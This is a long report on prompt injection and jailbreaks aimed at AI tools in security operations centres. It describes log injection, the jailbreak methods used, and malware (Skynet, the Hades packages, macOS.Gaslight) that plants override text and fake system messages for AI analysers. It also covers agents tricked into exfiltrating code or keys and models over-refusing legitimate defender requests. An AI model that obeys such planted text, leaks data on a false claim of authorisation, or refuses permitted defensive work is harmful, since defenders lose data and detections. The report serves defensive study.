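# Jailbreaking and prompt injection against AI security operations tools in hospitals and enterprises

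## Security operations centres, their AI tools and the two kinds of attack

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Large companies, hospitals and government departments run their own, or pay an outside firm to do the monitoring at night or around the clock. Since 2023, vendors have been building large language models into the software these teams use, at first to summarise and explain, and increasingly to respond to attacks as well.

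Language models in a security operations centre read security logs, which record what people, including attackers, send to the organisation's machines. An intruder who suspects that a model will read a log can therefore write text into it that is meant for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A jailbreak is a related attack that works through conversation with the model. Either attack can make a security tool miss an intrusion, misreport it or make it worse.

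### One alert, from web request to decision

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into five steps: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. A single web request can pass through all five steps.

Attacker-written fields are the parts of a record whose content an attacker chooses. Suppose an attacker tries to break into a hospital's appointment website using SQL injection. He types a fragment of database code into the username field of the login form, hoping the site's database will run it as a command. Whether or not this works, the web server writes a line in its log. The server generates some of that line, such as the time and its response code, and copies the rest from what the attacker sent. The copied parts are the page address he requested,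 the username he tried, and the user agent, a label that identifies the browser but that the sender can set to any text.

The server forwards the line to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts. The SIEM splits the line into fields and compares them with its detection rules. One rule looks for database code in fields meant for names. It matches, and an alert appears in the queue. Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual machines, or extended detection and response (XDR) software, which watches machines, networks and cloud services together. Both can cut a machine off from the network. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the yearly survey by the training company SANS Institute, found that 86% of SOCs discover incidents through endpoint alerts and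 78% through automated SIEM alerts, compared with 63% through deliberate hunting.

The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and what happens next. The analyst checks whether the server answered with an error or with data, whether the same source has tried other pages, and whether the database machine has done anything odd since. She then closes the alert as harmless, keeps an eye on it, or escalates it to colleagues who can block the source or isolate the server. If she closes a real alert by mistake, the attacker gains time, possibly a great deal, because nobody has a reason to reopen it.

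### Where language models have come in

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, describe the common design. Software fetches a batch of logs or alerts, places it in the model's context (the text available to the model when it answers) and prompts it for a label, a summary or advice on what to do. They name Microsoft Security Copilot, Google Security AI Workbench and various open-source tools as examples. For the hospital's alert, the label might be "malicious", the summary a paragraph in place of two hundred log lines, and the advice to block the source and check the database. Analysts also give models suspicious files and ask what the code does.

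A security assistant is a model that labels, summarises or advises, and leaves the action to a person. A security agent can also call tools to run a query, isolate a machine or change a firewall setting, sometimes with a person's approval and sometimes without it. Seymour writes in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, that security teams are now adding agents to every stage of their work, from triage through investigation and threat hunting to autonomous response.

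In the SANS survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% without one. About 38% use a vendor's product as it comes, 31% customise one and 20% build their own. SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) had put the share using such tools "out of the box" at 42%, so there has been a slight shift towards tailoring.

The 79% figure probably overstates the use of language models, because "AI or machine learning" includes older statistical software of the kind that antivirus products have used for years. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, reports 40% with AI deployed in the SOC and 56% still evaluating or piloting it. SANS Institute (2026) collected 444 responses, mainly from cybersecurity firms, banks, technology companies and government, so its survey is a weak guide to hospitals. None of the figures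 separates assistants from agents, although the possible damage depends most on that distinction.

The growth in security teams' use of AI is clearer than its current level. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* covers a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders. The share of organisations using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, while the share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response also rose, from 45% to 63%. Distrust of the AI's decisions has become the main obstacle to integration. Crowley worries about the opposite problem, "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". His worry is more relevant to prompt injection, because a false summary does harm only if somebody accepts it.

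### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training or its operator's rules forbid. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks that spread among users soon after the release of ChatGPT, in which the user invents a scenario where the chatbot has no restrictions, or has it simulate a "developer mode" with the filters off. In a SOC, the user would be an employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, who tries to get the security assistant to do something it should refuse.

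Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone other than its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker places it in data the model will read later. David C gives the indirect example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve him. The stranger at the hospital's login page would also use indirect injection, by putting his line in the user agent.

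One prompt can be both a jailbreak, which gets a model to break a rule, and an injection, which changes whose instructions it follows. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its confidential programming by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and repeat the start of its document. This was a direct injection, and it also made the chatbot do something its operator had prohibited. Early writers did not strictly separate the terms. Greshake and colleagues, for example, count prompts that get round content restrictions as prompt injections.

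The distinction still has a practical use for a SOC because the two attacks have different requirements. An attacker must reach an assistant's chat window to jailbreak it, but can inject text into a log by sending traffic to a public website. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who has no credentials or access to the internal network and knows only that some language model is used downstream. Log injection also usually doesn't have to overcome safety training, because models learn to refuse requests for weapons or malware, while "this event is harmless" is a routine output for a triage model.

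Injected text also takes different forms. It may simply order the model to disregard everything before it. It may falsely claim to come from an administrator or a security lead, a form known as false authority, which Pandey and Bhujang call persona hijack. Or it may imitate the end of the log data, or a finished verdict, so that the model treats the matter as settled. This is forged structure, which they call context manipulation. They add a fourth class, orders disguised as encoded or system-generated data.

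### Why the model cannot keep the evidence apart from its orders

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the log lines as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. It repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next and adds that token to the sequence. This procedure doesn't separate commands from data. Developers can label the log lines as data, and companies can train a model to give such labels weight. Both measures help, but a label is only more text in the same sequence, and training makes some answers less likely without ruling any out.

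David C contrasts this with SQL injection, which programmers did learn to prevent. With a parameterised query, a program passes the database its command and the user's input separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and he thinks they may never get one. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, he argues, programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but a language model stays confusable. He therefore thinks designers should concentrate on limiting what a successful injection can reach. His argument rules out a guarantee of safety but does not establish how often injections succeed in practice, which differs a good deal between models and tasks.

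Prompt injection is a worse problem in security data because attackers write part of that data. An attacker who uses a web page has to plant it and hope that the model retrieves it. In a SOC, a single request can carry both an intrusion and an instruction to overlook it. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, monitoring then delivers the attacker's text to the model without extra effort from the attacker, because logs are meant to record hostile traffic.

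Defenders also cannot simply discard hostile text. A mail program could perhaps drop a suspicious paragraph and lose little, but an analyst, or a model doing the analyst's job, needs the odd username and the strange page address to judge the event. A filter that removes suspicious content therefore removes evidence too. Anyone who read a user agent string asking for leniency would recognise it as an attack, because legitimate browsers have no reason to address the security team, but organisations buy these tools so that people don't have to read the raw log lines.

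Many tools also put a search step in front of the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software stores the logs in a searchable form, picks out the excerpts that best match the analyst's question and shows the model only those. If the search does not pick the attacker's line, the injection never reaches the model. But analysts ask about suspicious events, and Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* observes that an attacker can make his text look relevant by filling it with words used in alarms.

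### What the attacker may want

Seymour lists four effects an attacker can seek through the data a SOC collects: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls.

In the simplest case, called suppression, the model labels the attacker's request harmless, and the alert drops to the bottom of the queue or closes. Researchers measure this with the suppression rate, the share of malicious events that the model labels benign. The broader attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. Studies define success differently, so their rates can rarely be compared directly. A summary can also hide an intrusion without any false label, by omitting the relevant lines or describing them mildly.

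An attacker who cannot hide an intrusion may try to mislead the analyst instead, by making the AI tool's summary exaggerate a trivial event or identify the wrong machine while the intrusion continues elsewhere. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, the injected text tried to get the attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for reporting the incident. If a ticketing system had passed that summary on, the defenders might have sent their findings to the attacker.

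An attack can also stop the analysis. Greshake and colleagues listed attacks on availability, in which injected text makes a model useless to its user. In a SOC, the model refuses the task or returns nonsense, and alerts pile up for people to read by hand. This is the most obvious of the four aims because somebody will notice that the tool has failed, but a team that relies on the tool to keep up with its queue may still lose critical time.

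These attacks work even against an assistant that can only write text. An agent can also take actions, which an attacker can turn against its owner. David C suggests estimating the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. An agent that can isolate an infected machine can also isolate a healthy one, which in a hospital may be a machine that a ward needs. If the agent has permission to run commands, the attacker can run them through it. Pandey and Bhujang did not include agents in their experiments, but they expect agents to have a larger attack surface.

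### Earlier attacks on logs and on machine judgement

Attackers falsified logs long before language models read them. MITRE's *CAPEC-93*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes the standard method. The attacker puts line-break characters into a field such as a username. The program writes the field to its log unchanged, and the text after the break looks like a separate, genuine entry. The simplest version takes little skill, and attackers often use the method to hide traces of an earlier attack. In one of the catalogue's examples, recorded in 2006, a flaw in a PayPal toolkit let outsiders write false payment entries into a log. OWASP's *Log Injection* notes that such a log may later be read by a person or an automated tool. Prompt injections that forge structure use much the same trick on a language model.

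Machine learning brought a different weakness, and the best-known case involved Cylance's antivirus product. Its model used some 7,000 measured features to score program files from −1000 (certainly malicious) to +1000 (certainly harmless). Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) and found that many of these features depended on which text strings a file contained, and that strings from a popular game greatly raised a file's score. Appending those strings to a hacking tool raised its score from −852 to +999 without changing what the tool did. The same method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

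CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. Even at the lower rate, an unskilled attacker would not have to try for long. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and issued a patch three days later. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The appended strings acted as false evidence that a file was safe, and they outweighed the real evidence in the same file. They contained no instructions, and the Cylance model could not have followed any.

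Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that developers have built into thousands of other programs. It came from a feature, accepted by the project in 2013, that made the library look up certain references in the messages it logged, if necessary on an outside server. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), anyone who controlled part of a logged message could use this feature to make the machine fetch and run a program of their choosing. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, it became widely known on 9 December, and a corrected version came out the next day. US government analysts gave it a severity of 10.0, the highest possible score. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

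The Board, a panel set up by the US government, called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, although it also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Log4Shell closely resembles prompt injection, because in both cases software treats text in a log as an instruction. The Log4j developers could restrict the lookup feature without stopping the library from writing logs. Prompt injection can't be fixed the same way, because a language model has to respond to the text it is given to be useful.

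Until 2023, most work on attacking language models assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues instead placed instructions in material that a model would later retrieve, an attack they named indirect prompt injection. These instructions could steer Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. When Bing Chat read a web page from the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, instructions on the page that were invisible to human visitors affected its answers. The consequences they listed included false summaries and intrusion through connected tools. They also described hidden instructions in email, which an automated spam filter might be the first to read. They complained that companies were adding models to products faster than anyone tested the safeguards, and named Microsoft's Security Copilot among those products.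 They did not test injection through security logs; public demonstrations of that followed in 2025.

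## Jailbreaks: persuading a security assistant through its own chat window

Only someone who can type to a security assistant can jailbreak it, which usually means an employee or an intruder with a stolen account. If an outside firm monitors many organisations through one shared system, the firm's customers may be able to jailbreak it too.

### Who can reach the assistant, and what they can get

An employee already has a working login and may want records he has no right to see but the assistant can often reach. Mandiant, Google's security consulting firm, tested customers' AI applications throughout 2025. Its report *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) describes several tests in which an AI agent fetched information or performed tasks that should have been off limits. In one, the testers obtained data that should have been available only from a company device.

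In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware, attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*. Once inside, they may use the victim's own AI for much of the work. Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant told Infosecurity Magazine in *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that his testers had repeatedly tricked staff into letting them in and then used the company's approved AI to steal data and change policies.

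The closest evidence for shared services comes from a consumer product. Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes testers who used only the chat interface available to any user. They got the assistant to give them full control of the environment it ran in, removed its prompt-based guardrails and turned it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform. A firm that monitors several hospitals through one assistant would face a similar risk if it kept their data in one environment.

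In a SOC, other people's data would include logs and incident reports, which reveal where an organisation's defences are weak. The assistant's hidden instructions could also help an attacker because they may list the alerts it treats as routine and the tools it can call. An intruder might also ask it to close the incident caused by their own break-in, or to take an action its operator has forbidden. Kutscher has seen AI environments in which an attacker could change how the company classified its data and so bypass the software that stops confidential files from leaving.

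Some of these attacks don't require a jailbreak. Mandiant's testers got a detailed list of one agent's tools and capabilities by asking for it. An analyst's account may already have permission to close incidents, so someone who has stolen it could just ask the assistant to close them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost a credential this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). A researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page that silently stopped working. An attacker found the machine and told an agent to reveal the key it used to call its model, which it did. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use a lot of credits, and the key had no spending limit.

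### The main methods, and which still work

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse. Most jailbreaks therefore change how a request looks without changing what the attacker gets from it.

- **Role-play** wraps the request in a fiction, as the early ChatGPT jailbreaks did.
- **A claimed authorisation** is false authority typed into the chat, for example by a user who poses as a tester with permission.
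- **Gradual escalation** starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one, or splits a forbidden job into parts that each look ordinary. An intruder might ask which alerts close automatically, then why, and then for an exception covering one machine.
- **Disguised wording** hides the subject behind a code, another language or a euphemism.

Jailbreak prompts copied from the internet seem to be the weakest kind. According to Mandiant's March report, attackers tried published prompts early in 2025 to get ransomware code from Google's models, and failed. That August, a group with links to China posed as contestants in a capture-the-flag competition, a legal hacking game, to get Gemini's advice on exploiting particular software. This approach combines role-play with a claim of authorisation, and is harder to block because real contestants ask the same questions.

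Role-play remained in use in 2026. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) says several groups begin their search for software flaws with "persona-driven jailbreaking attempts", which may not have succeeded. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing refusal policies can fail when a user disguises a request or splits it up. The Mondaq testers likewise warn of chains of ordinary-looking requests.

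There is good evidence that these methods still work on deployed products, but it consists of individual cases. These cases do not establish a success rate for any 2026 model or which method works best. A rate measured on a bare model would also not apply to a security assistant built on it, because the vendor adds its own instructions, filters and tools.

### The assistant that joined a security test

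*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, from Help Net Security, describes a 2026 assessment by Mandiant. Mandiant tested an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the automated pipelines that build and release its software. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They then gave it an access token, a string that works like a password, for a repository they controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account.

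It did so without exceeding any of its permissions. Its job was to manage the repositories, which included reading and copying code. The network allowed the connection because the company had approved GitHub as a destination, and a rule that approves a whole website cannot distinguish the company's account there from a stranger's. The token was genuine because the testers owned the outside account and could grant access to it. Each of these controls covers only one step, and each step was allowed.

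Only the stated purpose was false, and the assistant could judge it only from the conversation. An employee who got the same request might have phoned the security team to check. The testers' story was partly true, because they were conducting an authorised test, but a criminal could have typed the same words.

This assistant handled code rather than alerts, but a security assistant may be easier to deceive in this way. Security teams regularly hire people to attack them, so a claim that an exercise is under way sounds normal. The assistant may also have access to incident records or credentials.

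The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, is a poor defence. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute warn that users can talk an agent into showing them records it was told to withhold. They want the software to check the user's own permissions before any record reaches the model. That would stop an employee from reading another department's incidents. It would have helped in Mandiant's test only if the testers were using the access of someone who had no right to the code. Limits on where an agent may send data, discussed later under permissions, address that case more directly.

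### A published flaw in a named security tool

Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for security problems, had a flaw that let outsiders give it instructions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University put instructions in the title of a proposed change. The tool followed them, running commands and publishing two credentials in a comment that labelled them as security findings. This was indirect injection because the researchers never chatted with the tool, but on a public project the attack requires hardly more access than a chat window does.

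Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Google paid $1,337 for a similar flaw in a Gemini tool. GitHub at first called the problem in its Copilot agent a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500. Guan got past all three layers of that agent's runtime protection, including a network firewall. As in Mandiant's test, the stolen data left through a channel that the firewall allowed, here an ordinary code upload.

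### When the model refuses the defender

Stricter refusals meant to stop jailbreaks can also hinder security teams, who have to ask how malware works and how an intruder got in. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused such requests, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided usable detail as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

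The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, and none of those about log analysis. An assistant that only sorts alerts may therefore rarely refuse, while one that examines suspicious files may refuse often. Some malware authors now try to provoke such refusals, as the next section describes.

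The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues first attribute this to vocabulary, but their further test suggests that the models responded to a general resemblance to harmful requests, of which single words are only a part. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827.

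The models were more likely to refuse defenders who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves caused much of the difference. The models refused 50% of prompts that combined a claim with attack vocabulary, but this figure is uncertain because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both.

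In Mandiant's test, by contrast, a claimed authorisation worked. One likely reason for the difference is the type of request. The students asked about malware and exploits, which safety training covers, whereas copying a repository is everyday work that a model has little reason to refuse. Both results indicate that a model cannot tell a true claim of permission from a false one, so it may refuse an honest defender or comply with someone who has no authorisation.

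Refusals could do more harm in a security agent than in an assistant. When an assistant refuses, the analyst can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues fear that an agent would skip the step and report the task complete. They also note that operators often tell an agent in its system prompt that it is authorised to analyse threats. This might increase refusals, though they did not test it.

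Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorisation. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, instead want models to judge a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. Their criteria are how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and complex it is, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Under these criteria, an attacker gains nothing by lying about who he is. Judging content has its own limit, since Mandiant's testers asked for nothing that looked dangerous, and neither approach lets the model check who is asking.

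### Looser models for vetted defenders

AI companies have begun doing that checking outside the conversation. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April it added further tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also says that the standard GPT-5.4 refuses many security questions outright, so the students' problem persisted after the 2024 models.

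Anthropic limited access to a much smaller group. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), about 40 organisations were getting its Mythos Preview model in April because the company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Limiting access this tightly reduces the chance of misuse, but it leaves out nearly every hospital and most enterprises.

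Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has looser restrictions, completed about 95% of advanced offensive-security tasks, compared with 1.5% to 2% for standard models. A gap this wide probably reflects refusals as well as differences in skill. In August 2026, OpenAI divided its related Daybreak programme into a Blue tier for defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking patches, and a Red tier for authorised research into vulnerabilities and exploits. A SOC can therefore get help with patches without holding an account that also helps with attacks.

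Vetting has the advantage of tying permission to an account rather than to a sentence anyone can type, so the company can verify the account and withdraw its permission. OpenAI says approved defenders using GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from its safety classifiers, though it still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

A thief who takes over the account also gets its permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a group Google calls UNC6780 already collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Mandiant's September report describes others who share premium accounts and register new ones automatically, partly to get around safety guardrails.

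Special access may also make an organisation a target. METR holds credentials for unreleased models and for models without the usual safeguards. In May 2026 it came under sustained attack from hackers who were apparently seeking profit and may have been after frontier models. They tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. METR found no sign that the hackers obtained any non-public data. The key it had lost in March gave access only to public models.

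For a security team, whether a permissive model is worth the risk depends on the task. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that it would add little to log triage, which even 2024 models did not refuse, and would help far more with malware analysis. A few specialists can do that analysis from a few closely guarded accounts.

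## Malware and software packages that address the AI analyst, 2025 to 2026

A model that analyses malware has to read what the malware's author wrote, so the author can include text addressed to the model. Since June 2025, security companies have found several malicious files containing such text. Some were experiments and others belonged to working criminal or state-linked operations, but there is little evidence so far that the text misleads the tools it targets.

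### How planted text reaches the model

Most malware arrives as a compiled program, made of machine instructions that people cannot easily read. An analyst usually starts by extracting its strings, the pieces of readable text in the file, such as web addresses and error messages, and may then use a decompiler to reconstruct something close to the original source code. Interpreting the result can take days, so analysts were quick to try language models on it.

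Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) traces the development of AI tools for malware analysis. The first tools gave analysts a dedicated model inside their usual software. Later tools automatically passed decompiled code to a model, which sometimes returned a full explanation of the program within seconds. By mid-2025, analysts were connecting general models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to their decompilers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The model can then read part of the program and choose what to examine next. Some setups also let it run commands on the analyst's machine.

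The attacker's words enter the model's context at each of these stages. Extracted strings include any sentences the attacker put in the program, and the decompiler shows them again in the code that uses them. Planting text is even easier in scripts, because they circulate as source code with comments included. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips, so an attacker can write anything in them without breaking the malware. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), points out that variable names would also work, since a model reads the words in a name that the computer treats only as a label.

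Malware authors normally scramble their strings to deny analysts clues. They can't do this as freely with text meant for an AI model, because it has to be legible by the time the model processes it. Defenders can therefore search for such text and find it too.

If the model can run commands, planted text could in principle make it attack the analyst's own computer. The three texts described below are meant only to cause a false verdict or to stop the analysis before the model gives any verdict.

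### Skynet, an unfinished program from June 2025

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus products. Strings in the file suggest its author called it Skynet. The program reads the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, but only prints the key to its own output and doesn't send it to anyone. It also starts a client for Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Check Point Research thought the program was a test version or one component of something larger.

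The planted text tells the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator that works through the code line by line, and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED" if it understands. The calculator role is probably a distraction. A tool that searches the model's reply for a verdict could treat this acknowledgement as the verdict and pass the file as clean.

Check Point Research first made sure that o3 could not do any damage, then had it examine the code. The model continued its analysis and did not print the phrase. GPT-4.1 gave a similar result. Check Point Research reports one outcome for each model and does not mention repeated runs, so the test shows only that the text failed against two leading models of the time in one setup. It did not cover the smaller, cheaper models that a company might choose for scanning thousands of files a day. The researchers still thought the attempt was probably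 nowhere near working, and said its author needed to get better at writing prompts.

They considered it significant because malware authors are slow to change their methods. Many still work from source code that leaked a decade ago, and they ignore plenty of known techniques that would make their malware harder to analyze. This author, however, addressed an AI analyst when such analysts were still new.

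Check Point Research compares this with the history of the sandbox, an isolated machine on which defenders run a suspicious file to see what it does. Once sandboxes became common, malware authors devised hundreds of ways to detect or escape them, and the researchers expect the same to happen with AI analysis. Sandbox evasion has become so routine that even the half-finished Skynet made six separate checks for a virtual machine, looking for traces in places such as the processor, the disk names and the list of running programs.

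### The Hades packages

A year later, similar text appeared in widely used software. Programmers build on packages downloaded from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Since September 2025, attackers have used a family of malware called Shai-Hulud to steal developers' credentials and publish infected packages. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) compares seven waves of these attacks and records text aimed at AI scanners only in the last, on 8 June 2026.

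That day, attackers published malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026). The packages include tools for patient phenotyping, which means recording patients' traits in a standard form for research. The malware is a JavaScript file that runs when a programmer starts Python or loads the infected package. It steals credentials for code repositories, package registries and cloud accounts.

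The file begins with a very long comment, followed by scrambled malware. The JavaScript runtime skips the comment and runs the malware, but a model reading the file from the top processes the comment first.

The companies that examined the packages disagree about the comment's purpose. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions, along with material meant to trigger a model's safety rules. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* adds that the comment contains a claim that the model has no safety guidelines, followed by a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. On this reading, the attacker wants the jailbreak to fail, because a model that refuses the request may never reach the malware.

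StepSecurity (2026) describes a different text, with instructions telling the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a reassuring report. Zscaler ThreatLabz follows this account but also lists fingerprints for two versions of the JavaScript file, so the companies may have been looking at different comments. A single comment could also contain both texts.

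The two versions would cause different failures. A false clean verdict looks the same as a correct one, so only a second check can reveal the mistake. A refusal leaves the scanner with no verdict, and the software around the model determines what happens next. Zscaler ThreatLabz warns that some pipelines may treat "refused to analyze" as a pass. Their owners can fix this without making the model harder to fool by adding a rule that sends every refused file to a person.

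It makes sense for an attacker to try to provoke a refusal. As the previous section described, models from 2024 often refused legitimate requests about malware analysis without provocation. When a tool gives the model a suspicious file together with a request for weapons, the model has a much stronger reason to refuse.

None of the three companies reports testing the comment on a model. The only sign that it worked is a Tom's Hardware report that a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file and got a message that the chat had been paused. Tom's Hardware calls this unscientific and expects dedicated malware scanners to be better configured. The user knew that the scan had stopped, but an automated pipeline might have gone on to the next file without telling anyone.

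There is equally little evidence that AI scanners resisted the comment. Socket's AI scanner did flag a package from the same campaign, but that package did not contain the comment. It contained only a loader that searched the victim's machine for the JavaScript file. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six bioinformatics packages within 30 minutes, but does not say whether a language model was involved. It does mention that the attackers had uploaded Python packages with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, which was an obvious clue unrelated to the text in the files.

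Socket considers the comment a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems" and useless against most other detection. Rules that match known patterns, tests for scrambled data, and tools that watch what a program does still work on the file. In some packages, the attackers also hid the command that starts the malware inside a compiled component, so a person or model that reviewed only the Python source would have seen nothing wrong.

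Socket counts 471 infected releases across the wider campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. If Zscaler ThreatLabz is right that only the June wave contained text aimed at AI scanners, the number of releases with such text is much closer to 60 than to 471.

StepSecurity found that the malware also searches an infected machine for the settings files of 14 AI coding assistants and similar tools, and adds text or commands that start the malware when a developer next opens the project. In a related attack on 5 June, someone used a compromised account to add four such files to a Microsoft project, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories in response. Three of the four files contained commands that the editing software runs automatically, so the attack did not depend on fooling a model. An analyst who opens an infected project in an AI coding tool may also start the malware she meant to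 examine.

### macOS.Gaslight and its 38 false messages

Skynet's text gave the model an order, while a more recent piece of Mac malware contains text written to convince the model that its own analysis session is breaking down. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes the program. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and the researchers noticed it in early June, when Apple added it to Macs' built-in malware detection. Unlike Skynet, it is a capable tool. Its operator can run commands on the infected Mac and retrieve files through the messaging service Telegram. It also carries a script for stealing browser data and the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords.

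The planted text takes up 3.5 kilobytes and consists of 38 fake system messages. Some report that a login token has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that an operation keeps failing. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities. In an example of forged structure, the author separated the messages with marks like those that analysis software uses to show a model where a file's contents begin and end. A model that mistakes these marks for real ones will treat the messages as reports from its own software.

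SentinelLABS thinks the aim is to make an AI agent abandon, cut short or refuse the analysis. Tool-using agents regularly receive genuine errors of this kind, and stopping is often the right response. The text therefore doesn't have to persuade the model that the program is harmless or get the model to break any rule. AI companies train models to ignore orders that appear in data, but this training may help less when the data contains a plausible error message instead.

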